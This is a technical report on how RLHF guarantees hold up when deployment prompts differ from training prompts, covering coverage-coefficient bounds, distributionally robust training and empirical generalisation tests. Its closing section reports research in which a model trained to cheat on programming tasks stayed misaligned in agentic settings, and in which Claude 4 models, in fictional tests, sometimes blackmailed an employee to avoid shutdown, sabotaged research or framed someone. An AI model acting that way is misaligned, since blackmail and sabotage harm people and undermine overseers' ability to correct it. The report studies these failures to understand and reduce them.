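Users choose the prompts in deployment, so these may differ from the prompts that developers chose for training. Most theory of RLHF ignores this difference. Wang and colleagues, for instance, consider many possible reward functions but assume one prompt distribution for both training and deployment. In a February 2026 paper, Tang and colleagues let the two distributions differ. They bound the gap between the score a developer measures for a policy and the policy's true score in deployment, with the KL penalty subtracted from both.

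The labelled comparisons here use the same prompts as training, drawn from ρ. The paper uses ρ for the deployment distribution, which this report calls ρ′. Both the true and the learned reward lie between 0 and 1. The paper reports no experiments, so we don't know how close the bound is to the real gap for a language model.

### Three sources of error

To measure a policy, a developer takes n prompts, samples k responses to each, and averages the learned reward minus β times the log probability ratio. A few samples can have extreme log ratios, so developers often clip the log ratio to between −τ and τ. The result can be wrong because the sample is finite, clipping changes the penalty, or the learned reward differs from the true reward. The total error is at most the sum of the errors from these three sources.

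The *sampling error* is, with 95% confidence, at most

(1 + 2βτ) · (√(2.19/n) + √(2.19/(n·k)))

For β = 0.05, τ = 5, 10,000 prompts and four responses to each, this comes to 0.033. Sampling more responses to the same prompts can't bring it below 0.022, because the first square root depends only on the number of prompts. The developer would do better to spread the same 40,000 responses over 40,000 prompts, which also gives 0.022. But reading a new prompt also takes computation, and if it takes eight times as much as generating a response, four responses per prompt is the best choice under this bound.

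The *KL clipping error* is at most β times the average amount by which log ratios exceed the threshold τ, and more data doesn't reduce it. The three-response policy at β = 0.05 gives response C half the time, with a log ratio of 6.2. A threshold of 5 cuts 1.2 from that ratio, so the measured score is 0.03 too high. Tang and colleagues derive a rule for balancing this error against the sampling error, which grows with τ. For the sample above, the rule clips about the most extreme 4.4% of log ratios.

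The *reward shift error* is the reward model's average error on the policy's responses in deployment. Of the three errors, only this one involves human judgement, and evaluating the policy on more prompts does not change it.

The sampling bound assumes that the n prompts come from ρ′. A developer who evaluates only on training prompts introduces a fourth error, which the theorem does not cover, because the learned score changes when the prompts change.

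The first theorem also requires the developer to fix the policy before seeing the evaluation data. A second theorem by Tang and colleagues covers policies selected with that data. Choosing the best of 20 saved checkpoints raises the sampling error by only about 36%. The increase is much larger for a policy *trained* on the evaluation prompts, because the theorem then adds a term that compares the distribution of trained parameters with one fixed in advance. If each of a billion parameters contributed only a thousandth of a nat to that term, the sampling error for 10,000 prompts could exceed 7, while rewards range from 0 to 1. Developers can avoid this problem by holding out some prompts for evaluation.

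### Change of measure

We want the average of the reward error e over deployment, but human labels provide evidence about e only on the labelled data. The derivation therefore rewrites the deployment average in terms of an average over the labelled data, a step called a *change of measure*.

In the labelled data, a prompt x with response y has probability ρ(x)·π_ref(y|x). In deployment, it has probability ρ′(x)·π̂(y|x). Let v(x, y) be the second probability divided by the first. Multiplying by v turns an average over the labelled data into an average over deployment, so

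E_deployment[e] = E_labelled[v·e]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most the root mean square of v times the root mean square of e. The root mean square of v is the coverage coefficient, which we can call C. Since v averages 1 over the labelled data, C equals √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence between deployment and the labelled data. With ε for the mean squared reward error on the labelled data, this gives

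**reward shift error ≤ C·√ε**

Because it averages squared ratios, this coefficient is usually much smaller than the largest ratio in Song and colleagues' theorem.

The bound applies to a single policy's score. To bound the policy's lead over the reference in deployment, we can apply the same step to the difference between the two policies' average errors. This difference is the average of (ρ′/ρ)·(w − 1)·e over the labelled data, where w is again the ratio π̂(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and Cauchy–Schwarz limits its size too. If the policy is still the same as the reference, w is 1 everywhere and the difference is zero, whatever the users ask.

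### A prompt factor and a policy factor

The ratio v is the product of ρ′(x)/ρ(x), which depends only on the prompts, and w, which depends on the policies. Tang and colleagues use this to split the coefficient:

**C ≤ C_prompt × C_policy**

C_prompt is the root mean square of ρ′/ρ over the training prompts. C_policy is the largest value, across prompts, of the root mean square of w over the reference policy's responses to a prompt.

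KL regularisation can limit only C_policy, because the penalty compares two policies' responses to the same prompt and doesn't depend on ρ′. If β is so high that π̂ equals π_ref, C_policy is 1 but C_prompt is unchanged.

The KL penalty limits even C_policy only loosely. In the three-response example, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises C_policy from 1.8 to 15.7. The penalty is also an average over training prompts, while C_policy depends on the worst prompt. A policy that matches the reference on 99 of 100 prompts and has a KL of 20 nats on the other has an average KL of only 0.2 nats.

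In Tang and colleagues' analysis, π_ref also generates the labelled responses. When those responses come from other models, a strong KL penalty keeps π̂ close to a policy whose responses may be rare in the reward model's training data, and C_policy stays above 1 however large β is. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* studies this mismatch between π_ref and the source of the labelled responses when users have different preferences. It attributes an exponential loss of quality found in earlier analyses to the mismatch rather than to RLHF itself.

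The other half of the bound, √ε, also has a lower limit if the reward model can't express the true reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that, in this case, the reward model that best fits one policy's responses is generally not the best fit for another's.

### When a rare kind of prompt becomes common

Suppose there are two kinds of prompt. On familiar ones, the learned policy beats the reference by 0.06. On a rare kind, it loses by 0.40. If 1% of the training prompts are of the rare kind, the average lead is

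0.99 × 0.06 − 0.01 × 0.40 = +0.055

If the share rises to 20% in deployment, the lead becomes 0.80 × 0.06 − 0.20 × 0.40 = −0.032. The lead turns negative once the share passes 0.06/0.46, or about 13%. Neither the policy nor the reward model has changed, and the floor on the training prompts still holds.

The prompt coefficient for this shift is

C_prompt = √(0.20²/0.01 + 0.80²/0.99) = √4.65 ≈ 2.16

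So the same reward model can have more than twice as large an error bound in deployment as in training.

A loss of 0.40 can arise when, on rare prompts, the reference gives a bad response one time in five and the learned policy always gives it. The bad response is 0.5 worse than the alternative, but the reward model overrates it by 0.6, so it scores 0.1 higher. The reward model is exact on everything else. The bad response makes up 0.2% of the labelled data, so √ε is only 0.027. C_policy is √5, or 2.24, provided the policy has moved less on familiar prompts than on the rare ones.

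| | Training (1% rare) | Deployment (20% rare) |
|---|---|---|
| True lead over the reference | +0.055 | −0.032 |
| Lead in learned reward | +0.060 | +0.064 |
| Average reward error of π̂ | 0.006 | 0.120 |
| Bound, C_prompt × C_policy × √ε | 0.060 | 0.129 |

In deployment, the lead measured by the learned reward grows slightly, while the true lead turns negative. The bound is nearly exact there because the reward model's error is concentrated on the prompts and responses that became more common. In training, the bound is ten times too high. The KL penalty does little to discourage the bad response, because raising that response's probability from 20% to 100% adds 1.6 nats on an affected prompt but only 0.016 nats on average over training prompts.

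Even with a perfect reward model, updates that help on common prompts could also cause the loss as a side effect. In that case, using the reward model to score both policies' responses to deployment prompts would reveal the loss without new human labels.

### A bound from total variation distance

A simpler bound on the damage from prompt shift uses the *total variation distance* between the two prompt distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of prompts. This distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all prompts. For the shift from 1% to 20%, it is 0.19.

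If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learned policy's lead on any prompt lies between −1 and +1. Moving one percentage point of probability from one prompt to another can therefore lower the average lead by at most 0.02. So the average lead can fall by at most twice the total variation distance.

In the example, the bound permits a fall of 0.38, from +0.055 to −0.325. The actual fall is 0.087, less than a quarter as much. The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, a lead of +1 on the prompts that became rarer and −1 on those that became more common, while the real leads differ by only 0.46. A developer who knew the leads on both kinds of prompt could multiply 0.46 by 0.19 to get the exact fall and would not need the bound.

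With a starting lead of 0.055, the bound ensures a positive lead only if less than 2.8% of the probability has moved. Its advantage over the coverage coefficient is that it never exceeds 2 and never involves dividing by a small probability. It starts from the *true* lead on training prompts, so it doesn't replace the earlier argument about reward-model error.

Developers can also train for such shifts. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, optimise for the worst prompt distribution within a chosen total variation distance of the training data. For each batch, their algorithm finds the worst-case weighting within that distance, then updates the model on the reweighted batch. They train both the reward model and the policy this way.

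In the example, reweighting only the policy's training could make matters worse, because it would put extra weight on the rare prompts, where the reward model prefers the bad response. Reweighting the reward model's training as well gives more weight to the comparisons it gets wrong, which could correct the error if labellers had seen enough of them.

Mandal and colleagues found small gains at small distances. A 2-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons from outside the training data, rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at a distance of 0.2. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat. The average dropped to 61.0% at a distance of 0.4, and to 46.4% at 1.0, which allows any distribution. Under PPO, a distance of 0.1 raised scores on two outside test sets by 1.2 and 1.7 points, while 0.2 left both slightly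 below ordinary PPO.

The robust version of DPO also did better on the familiar test set, rising from 60.9 to 64.5 at the largest distance. We wouldn't expect that from protection against prompt shift alone. The reweighting may help mostly by concentrating on hard examples. Mandal and colleagues say they don't know why the method improves reasoning.

### Prompts that never occurred in training

The prompt coefficient grows quickly as a kind of prompt becomes rarer in training. These are its values when that kind makes up 20% of deployment:

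| Share in training | C_prompt |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.16 |
| 0.1% | 6.4 |
| 0.01% | 20 |
| 0 | infinite |

If the policy behaves the same way in every row, its lead in deployment stays at or near −0.032. The coefficient measures how little can be learned from the training data about a kind of prompt, and the harm can be large or small at any value of the coefficient.

If the new prompts have a training share of zero, reweighting the labelled data cannot produce an average over them. Tang and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, so their theorem gives no bound. Even without a bound, a model that has learned to summarise news articles politely and accurately may do the same for legal documents. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* found that RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning to new inputs, especially under larger shifts.

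The total variation bound stays finite here. If the new kind of prompt makes up 20% of deployment, the lead can fall by at most 0.40. The bound is correct but useless, because it allows for the worst possible outcome on every new prompt.

A better guarantee for prompts absent from training requires assuming that they share structure with the training prompts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* makes this assumption through its linear reward model. If there are enough training prompts and the responses to them vary enough in every direction of the feature space, the training objective has only one stationary point in the region considered, and the policy at that point has exactly the right weights. That policy is optimal on every prompt that the same features describe, including kinds that never occurred in training.

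With 2,000 features and feature vectors of length at most 1, the theorem's condition requires more than 10¹³ prompts. Far fewer may be enough, but the paper notes that real prompts rarely vary enough to meet the assumption. Tang and colleagues describe their analysis as more general because it permits any reward model learned from comparisons. That generality means it gives no guarantee where there are no labelled data.

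Even a firm guarantee on prompts absent from training might be of little use, because it would be relative to the reference policy, which may do poorly on tasks that its own fine-tuning examples didn't include. Suppose the reference policy scores 0.70 on familiar prompts and 0.20 on a new kind that makes up 20% of deployment. Its average falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A learned policy that beats it by 0.06 on every prompt averages 0.66 overall and 0.26 on the new kind. The guarantee holds on every prompt, but users get worse responses on average than the reference policy gave in training.

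For some new prompts, a good response might be to refuse, ask a question or hand over to a person. If the reference policy rarely does these things, matching it is a low standard.

### What logged prompts can reveal

A developer who keeps a log of deployment prompts can estimate C_prompt by sorting the logged prompts and the training prompts into categories and comparing each category's share. Merging categories can lower the estimate but never raise it. For example, if medical questions make up 10% of prompts before and after deployment, that category shows no shift, even if overdose questions have grown from 1% of medical questions to a third. If the categories are very fine, most will contain too few prompts to give a reliable ratio.

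A kind of prompt can have a nonzero probability in training even if none appear in the training data. If it is missing from a random sample of 10,000 training prompts, its true share is probably below 0.03%. If it now makes up 20% of deployment prompts, this implies a coefficient of at least about 11, with no upper limit.

The policy ratios are easier to obtain, because developers can compute the probability of any response under both models. The mean square of w over the reference policy's responses equals the mean of w over the learned policy's responses. It is usually better to sample from the learned policy, because the reference policy seldom produces responses like C. But C_policy depends on the worst prompt, and a sample of prompts cannot establish how bad the worst one is.

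Developers can also run both policies on the logged prompts and compare their learned rewards and KL divergences. This catches losses that show up in the learned reward. It would miss the overrated response in the example, where the lead in learned reward was +0.064.

We still can't observe the true reward, so we can't calculate ε. Tang and colleagues say that we typically can't measure the mean squared reward error directly from pairwise labels. One obstacle is the constant c(x), which we can't determine from comparisons. It cancels when we compare two policies but contributes fully to Tang and colleagues' ε.

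Developers can measure how often a reward model agrees with fresh labels. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measures accuracy and calibration when the prompts, the responses or both change, including changes of language. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also tests prompt shift and response shift separately. Such tests help show which kind of new data to collect. If half of all labelled comparisons used prompts from the deployment log, C_prompt in the example would fall from 2.16 to 1.05. With that mix, no shift could push C_prompt above √2, even one that introduced new kinds of prompt, though the reward model would still have to learn to score those prompts accurately.

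Fresh labels also allow a more direct check, in which people compare the two policies' responses to logged prompts. In the example, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the learned policy would win about 49% of comparisons overall. With 1,000 comparisons the standard error is 1.6 points, so this would look like a tie. On the 200 comparisons from the rare kind of prompt, it would win about 40%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the loss would be fairly clear if those comparisons were analyzed separately. A kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of deployment would supply about one comparison, which is too few to reveal a loss.

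## Summarisation and chat models tested on unfamiliar prompts

The most direct way to test the guarantee under prompt shift is to give a learned policy and its reference policy the same unfamiliar prompts and compare their responses. Robert Kirk and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 for *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Almost all earlier papers had evaluated RLHF on the same kind of prompts used in training.

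### From Reddit posts to news articles

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. They reused the posts and comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues and trained the RLHF policy with PPO with β = 0.05. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model. The unfamiliar prompts were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

The instruction-following models were supervised and RLHF versions of the same base model, taken from AlpacaFarm, an earlier research project. The familiar test set was generated in the same way as the training instructions. One unfamiliar set, AlpacaEval, draws on several public collections of instructions. The other, Sequential Instructions, is harder because each request has several steps that often build on one another.

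GPT-4 compared each response with a fixed answer, written by a human for summaries and by an older OpenAI model for instructions. RLHF and best-of-16 both had higher win rates than the supervised model on every test set, familiar or not. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF on summaries and worse on instructions.

All three systems did worse on news articles than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts. The floor applies to the learned policy's lead over the reference policy, not to the size of this drop, called the *generalisation gap*. The gaps were also similar on AlpacaEval, but on Sequential Instructions RLHF lost much less than the supervised model, so its lead grew. This suggests that RLHF's gains don't simply vanish away from the training prompts. RLHF doesn't always generalise better, though, since on the milder shifts its gap was sometimes slightly larger than the supervised model's.

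The ranking also held for OPT, an older family of models, at the largest size tested. In the OPT experiments, the researchers trained on one part of the Reddit data, such as shorter posts or posts from a single forum, and tested on the rest. Splitting by forum or sentiment produced only mild shifts, which barely affected the supervised models' scores. A reward model trained on all the data scored the outputs, so it may share errors with the reward models used in training.

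The evidence from human judges is more limited. On 25 news articles, GPT-4 rated the RLHF summary above the human-written one six times, and the supervised summary above it twice. Human labellers who judged the same summaries gave both models a win rate of 30%. With so few articles, the standard error of the difference is around ten points, which is too large to confirm or rule out a lead for RLHF. On a larger set of existing news comparisons, GPT-4 matched the human choice 65.5% of the time, about as often as labellers agree with each other. That makes GPT-4 a reasonable judge, but a bias towards the style of RLHF summaries could still account for part of the lead.

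Nobody has established why RLHF generalises as it does. Kirk and colleagues mention one possible reason, that RLHF trains a model on text it has produced itself, whereas supervised training uses only text from the demonstrations. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* presents its bound as theoretical evidence for the observed generalisation. However, its n^(−1/2) rate applies to new prompts from the training distribution, so it fits the unseen Reddit posts better than the news articles.

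### The cost in diversity

To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike than supervised ones, both in wording and in meaning as a language model represents it. A measure based on how often summaries contradict each other showed no clear difference. Summaries of *different* posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF. The reward model alone can't explain this, because best-of-16 used the same reward model and kept about as much variety across posts as the supervised model.

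The guarantee allows such a loss because it covers only average reward. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally among 16 summaries and the learned policy always gives the same one. The KL divergence is log 16, or 2.8 nats, so the penalty is 0.14 at β = 0.05. If the chosen summary's learned reward is more than 0.14 above the average for the 16, the learned policy scores higher than the reference policy even after the penalty.

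A higher β should therefore preserve diversity, but in experiments with β from 0.01 to 1, higher values generally produced less diverse and worse summaries. According to the closed form, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy as β grows, so the training runs at high β were probably far from the optimum.

### Two ways to lose the lead

A learned policy can lose its advantage over the reference policy on new prompts because the reward model misranks responses there, or because the policy doesn't generalise from the training prompts. Only the reward model's errors affect best-of-n, because it applies the reward model directly to each new prompt's samples. The highest learned reward among 16 samples is never below their average, so E[r̂] under best-of-n is at least E[r̂] under the model it samples from, whatever the prompts. This step of the basic proof fails for RLHF under prompt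 shift. Because it holds for best-of-n, only the difference in reward-model error can make best-of-n worse than the reference policy.

In the summarisation test, the reward model agreed with 75.8% of human choices on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles. Agreement among labellers fell by about the same amount, from roughly 70% to 66%, so the reward model may not have become worse. Best-of-16 also had the same generalisation gap as the supervised model it sampled from. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model generalised almost perfectly and that best-of-16 did worse on news because its samples were worse.

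### Reward models on new prompts

Later reward models have had more mixed results. Mandal and colleagues trained ordinary reward models as baselines for their robust ones, using 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. The model built on Google's Gemma 2B agreed with 76.5% of held-out comparisons from the same collection. On outside data, it scored 83.3% on HHH Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and 72.7% on human judgements of MT-Bench answers. Accuracy did not consistently fall on outside data, but the sets differ in difficulty.

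HHH Alignment was also less unfamiliar than it looks, because Unified-Feedback includes hh-rlhf, a large set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers retrained the ordinary model without hh-rlhf, its accuracy on HHH Alignment fell to 78.2% in one run and 79.6% in another.

RewardBench shows how much an average can conceal. These are some of its subsets, for single runs of the ordinary reward model on two base models:

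| Type of comparison | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 99.0% | 100% |
| Python code | 81.1% | 92.1% |
| Questions a model should not answer | 50.0% | 59.6% |
| Mathematical solutions | 47.7% | 51.0% |
| Adversarial instruction following | 21.7% | 50.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%. In the last row, the worse response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction, and the smaller reward model scores it above the better one almost four times out of five. If a policy could produce both responses, optimising that reward would make the policy worse on such prompts. RewardBench changes the prompts and the responses together, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from each.

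### Policies on new prompts

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, provide more recent evidence on whether policies keep their lead. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, by several methods and measured the share of programming problems each version solved at the first attempt:

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
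| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.76% | 69.40% | 40.54% |
| PPO | 84.15% | 68.60% | 37.84% |
| DPO | 78.05% | 70.60% | 24.13% |

PPO doesn't beat the supervised model on any of the three tests. Its deficit on HumanEval is one problem out of 164, and its deficits on the other two are also small enough to be chance. DPO's loss of 16 points on LiveCodeBench is too large to be chance. The supervised model is listed as a competing method, so it may not be the exact policy that PPO and DPO started from. The tests also measure whether a model solves a problem, which is different from whether a judge prefers its answer. Even with these caveats, the results don't support a general rule that RLHF beats supervised training on unfamiliar prompts, although the 2023 results show that it can.

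### Training for the worst mix of prompts

Mandal and colleagues use a robust training method that gives more weight in every batch to the examples on which the model does worst. They apply it first to the reward model and then to the policy.

A batch of five comparisons might have reward-model losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.4. The loss is minus the log of the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeller's choice, so 1.4 corresponds to a probability of 25%, and a guess would give 0.69. In ordinary training, each comparison has a weight of 0.2. A total variation distance of 0.2 allows the method to move 0.2 of the total weight, and the batch's weighted average loss rises most if that weight moves from the easiest comparison to the hardest.

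| Distance | Weights, from easiest to hardest | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 or more | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.40 |

The model then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss. At a distance of 0.2, the hardest comparison has double weight and the easiest has zero weight.

A comparison can have a high loss because it is hard or because the labeller made a mistake, and the weights don't distinguish between the two. At the largest distances, the model learns from only one comparison per batch, which may often be mislabelled. This may be why average accuracy on RewardBench fell below 50% at a distance of 1.

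To train the policy, the method samples a response to each prompt and gives more weight to the prompts with the lowest learned reward after the KL penalty. Let W(π) be a policy's score on the worst mix of prompts within the chosen distance. The reference policy is again a candidate, so a successful optimiser returns a policy with W(π̂) ≥ W(π_ref). This floor can be weak because the two policies may have different worst mixes, and W(π_ref) can be far below the reference policy's score in actual deployment.

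Suppose half the training prompts are easy and half are hard, the distance is 0.2, the reward model is perfect and the KL penalty is negligible:

| | Easy | Hard | Training mix | 70% hard | 70% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| Learned policy | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.495 | 0.555 |

Both policies score worst on the mix with 70% hard prompts. The learned policy scores higher than the reference policy there, so the robust objective prefers it. But the learned policy scores lower than the reference policy on the training mix, and almost 0.1 lower if most deployment prompts are easy. Robust training of this kind can therefore lose the usual guarantee that the learned policy does at least as well as the reference policy on the training mix.

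One remedy would be to subtract the reference policy's average score on each prompt before looking for the worst mix. The reference policy would then score zero on every mix, so the best policy under this objective would do at least as well as the reference policy, in learned reward after the penalty, on every mix within the allowed distance. The subtraction would also remove the unknown constant c(x), which can otherwise give a prompt extra weight just because the reward model scores all its responses low.

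### What the convergence theorems require

Mandal and colleagues prove that their reward training comes within order ε of the lowest possible worst-case loss if the true reward is linear in known features. The number of training steps must grow as 1/ε², and so must the batch size, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The batches must be large because the method chooses the worst weights separately for each batch, which exaggerates random sampling variation. The resulting bias shrinks as √(log n/n) for a batch of n. Ignoring constant factors, it is 0.42 for the 16 comparisons per GPU in the experiments and 0.03 for 10,000. Linearity prevents training from getting stuck at a poor solution. Without it, the researchers expect convergence only to a point where no small change improves the worst-case loss.

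The theorem for the policy step needs far more samples. It assumes that log probabilities are linear in features, up to normalisation, and that every prompt has probability at least ν. The required batch size grows as 1/ν². With 400,000 equally likely prompts, 1/ν² alone is 1.6 × 10¹¹.

The theorem also assumes that every example in a batch keeps a weight of at least q_min, which must be positive. The example above breaks this assumption because the easiest comparison gets zero weight. In general, a total variation distance of ρ removes all weight from about a fraction ρ of the batch. The required batch size also grows as 1/q_min². Since q_min can't exceed 1/n in a batch of n examples, enlarging the batch increases the required size faster than the actual size. The experiments use PPO with reweighted advantages instead of the theorem's algorithm, so only the experimental results can support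 that policy step.

### Results on other test sets

The table compares each ordinary method with its best robust version on test sets from outside Unified-Feedback. For policies, I use the reported accuracy at ranking pairs of existing responses, which does not measure the quality of what a policy writes.

| Method | Base model | Test set | Ordinary | Best robust | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
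| Reward model | Gemma 2B | RewardBench | 72.3% | 72.9% | 0.2 |
| Reward model | Mistral 7B | RewardBench | 79.3% | 78.8% | 0.2 |
| PPO | Gemma 2B | HHH Alignment | 66.9% | 68.1% | 0.1 |
| PPO | Gemma 2B | MT-Bench | 59.9% | 61.6% | 0.1 |
| DPO | Gemma 2B | HHH Alignment | 69.2% | 70.6% | 0.8 |
| DPO | Gemma 2B | MT-Bench | 61.1% | 64.4% | 0.4 |
| DPO | Mistral 7B | HHH Alignment | 75.5% | 80.6% | 0.4 |
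| DPO | Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | 67.7% | 73.2% | 1.0 |

The evidence is strongest for DPO, where the gains reach five points on the larger model, and weak for reward models. On Mistral 7B, the robust reward model did worse than the ordinary one at every distance. Without hh-rlhf in the training data, the ordinary Gemma reward model scored 75.8% on MT-Bench, and every robust version trained with the total variation distance scored lower. A second run of the same ordinary model scored 73.6%, so chance alone can produce differences as large as most of the reward-model gains.

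The improvement in reasoning also comes mainly from the mathematics subset. In a single run at a distance of 0.2, the Gemma reward model's accuracy on mathematical solutions rose from 47.7% to 61.7%, while its average accuracy on code in six programming languages changed little. Under robust PPO at a distance of 0.1, accuracy rose from 14.1% to 38.3% on the mathematics subset but fell on code in all six languages.

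The table omits PPO on Mistral 7B, where the robust version appears to gain as much as 26 points on MT-Bench. Ordinary PPO scored only 31.3% on MT-Bench and 36.8% on the familiar test set, both well below chance, so the robust version is being compared with a training run that had gone wrong.

Small distances lowered accuracy on familiar prompts only slightly, if at all. The Gemma reward model's accuracy on Unified-Feedback was 76.5% with ordinary training, 76.4% at a distance of 0.2 and 75.4% at 1.0. PPO's accuracy stayed within about half a point of its ordinary-training result at every distance, and DPO's rose.

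### Variants from 2026

Jin and colleagues reweight parts of responses instead of whole prompts. They start from Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a form of PPO that also uses a DPO-trained model to reward individual tokens. Their method, DRTO, splits each response into at most eight spans at tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 5%, which often mark a new step in the reasoning. DRTO then gives more weight to spans with a high training loss. In the χ² version with a radius of 0.1, the loss becomes the average of the span losses plus 0.32 times their standard deviation.

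DRTO scored up to 4.4 percentage points higher than RTO on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and up to 2.7 points higher on LiveCodeBench, but took about 16% longer to train. On code, much of the improvement only reverses RTO's losses relative to the supervised model. RTO solved 60.6% of MBPP, nearly nine points less than the supervised model, while the two versions of DRTO solved 69.0% and 70.2%. On LiveCodeBench, the better version of DRTO only matches the supervised model's 40.54%. Recovering the nine points on MBPP is still worthwhile for a developer who wants to avoid doing worse than the supervised model.

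*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) mainly addresses a change in users' preferences. Its method, DRO-REBEL, samples two responses to a prompt and fits the change in their log probabilities to the difference in their learned rewards. It then makes this regression robust, using one of three distances (Wasserstein, KL or χ²).

For linear rewards and well-covered data, the paper proves that the squared error in the policy's parameters can fall as d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of samples. Earlier bounds for robust DPO fell only as √(d/n). With 2,000 features and 400,000 samples, the two rates give 0.005 and 0.07, ignoring constants. The paper also reports better results than earlier robust and ordinary methods on mixtures of preferences absent from training. A smaller error in the parameters doesn't by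 itself guarantee that the policy will outperform the reference policy on new prompts.

### Who chooses the distance?

None of these theorems determines what distance a developer should use. In the table of results, the best value ranges from 0.1 to 1.0, depending on the method, the model and the test set. Choosing the value that scores best on an outside test set makes that set part of the tuning. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by choosing their settings using only familiar prompts, since a developer wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones in advance.

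A single run can also mislead. In one set of single runs, the Gemma reward model trained at a distance of 0.4 had the best RewardBench average, 74.6%. Over five runs, the average at that distance was 61.0%, more than eleven points below ordinary training.

A developer with a log of deployment prompts could use it to estimate how far the prompts have shifted. But the developer could also see from the log which kinds of prompt had become more common, and give those more weight directly. Training for the worst case is most useful when the direction of the shift is unknown, but then there is little evidence about its size either.

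### Prompts missing from the data

Robust training of this kind only changes the weights of examples already in the batch, so it can't help with prompts that never occurred in training, the case in which the prompt coefficient becomes infinite. If questions about overdoses are absent from training and make up 20% of deployment, the total variation distance is 0.2, but robust training with that distance still can't help with those questions.

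A Wasserstein distance is more promising here because it measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another. The worst case can then include prompts that are close to the training prompts but absent from them. Sahu and Wells implement this by penalising the gradient of the loss, to keep the loss from rising steeply near the training examples. If the loss rises by at most 2 per unit of distance and examples move by 0.1 on average, the average loss can rise by at most 0.2.

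That protection depends on measuring distance so that nearby prompts call for similar responses. A question about the normal dose of a painkiller and one about a fatal dose may differ by a single word but need very different responses. Mandal and colleagues leave designing a suitable measure for text as an open problem.

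## Safety training that held in chat and failed in agentic tasks

In an *agentic* task, a language model uses tools to do things such as send email, run code or query a database, often over many steps that nobody reads one by one. Its prompt includes the tool descriptions and the results of earlier steps, so deploying a chat-trained model as an agent causes prompt shift even if users ask for exactly the same things.

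In 2023, Wei and colleagues introduced the term *mismatched generalisation* for cases where a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a clear case in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and gave it RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic ones. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

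### The gap in Claude 4's training

Anthropic had a similar problem with its commercial models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace its causes in the Claude 4 family and measure several remedies. In one of their fictional dilemmas, the model learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

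Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: safety training may have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities may have taught it, or safety training may have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible, because nearly all the safety data consisted of chats without tools.

Part of their evidence is that a smaller model's behaviour on the agentic tests improved during reinforcement learning on safety tasks. This counts against the idea that safety training rewarded blackmail. It is weaker evidence about training for other abilities, since the run used only safety tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that training for other abilities can do harm, because their model's misbehaviour started with cheating at programming.

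### A floor that holds and doesn't help

If safety training includes no agentic prompts, the model can behave arbitrarily badly with tools without violating the RLHF floor. If agentic prompts made up 1% of safety training and half of deployment, the prompt coefficient would be about 5. Chat tests would correctly show that training had worked on chat prompts, but they would not measure behaviour with tools.

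But the failure in Claude 4 may not have violated the guarantee, even on agentic tasks. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training covers too little, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about rogue AI. If RLHF leaves the reference policy's behaviour on agentic tasks unchanged, the learned policy does as well as the reference there, which satisfies the guarantee. In the run on safety tasks, the learned policy did better than the supervised model it started from. So the more likely problem is that the reference policy was poor at these tasks and RLHF improved it too little. Checking this for Claude 4 itself would require running the same tests on the model from which its RLHF started.

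Selecting training responses with the reward model gave worse results than simply having a language model remove the responses that contained misbehaviour. The researchers think the reward model was badly calibrated on good behaviour in such dilemmas. Adding agentic prompts to RLHF would have lowered the prompt coefficient but not the reward model's error on those prompts.

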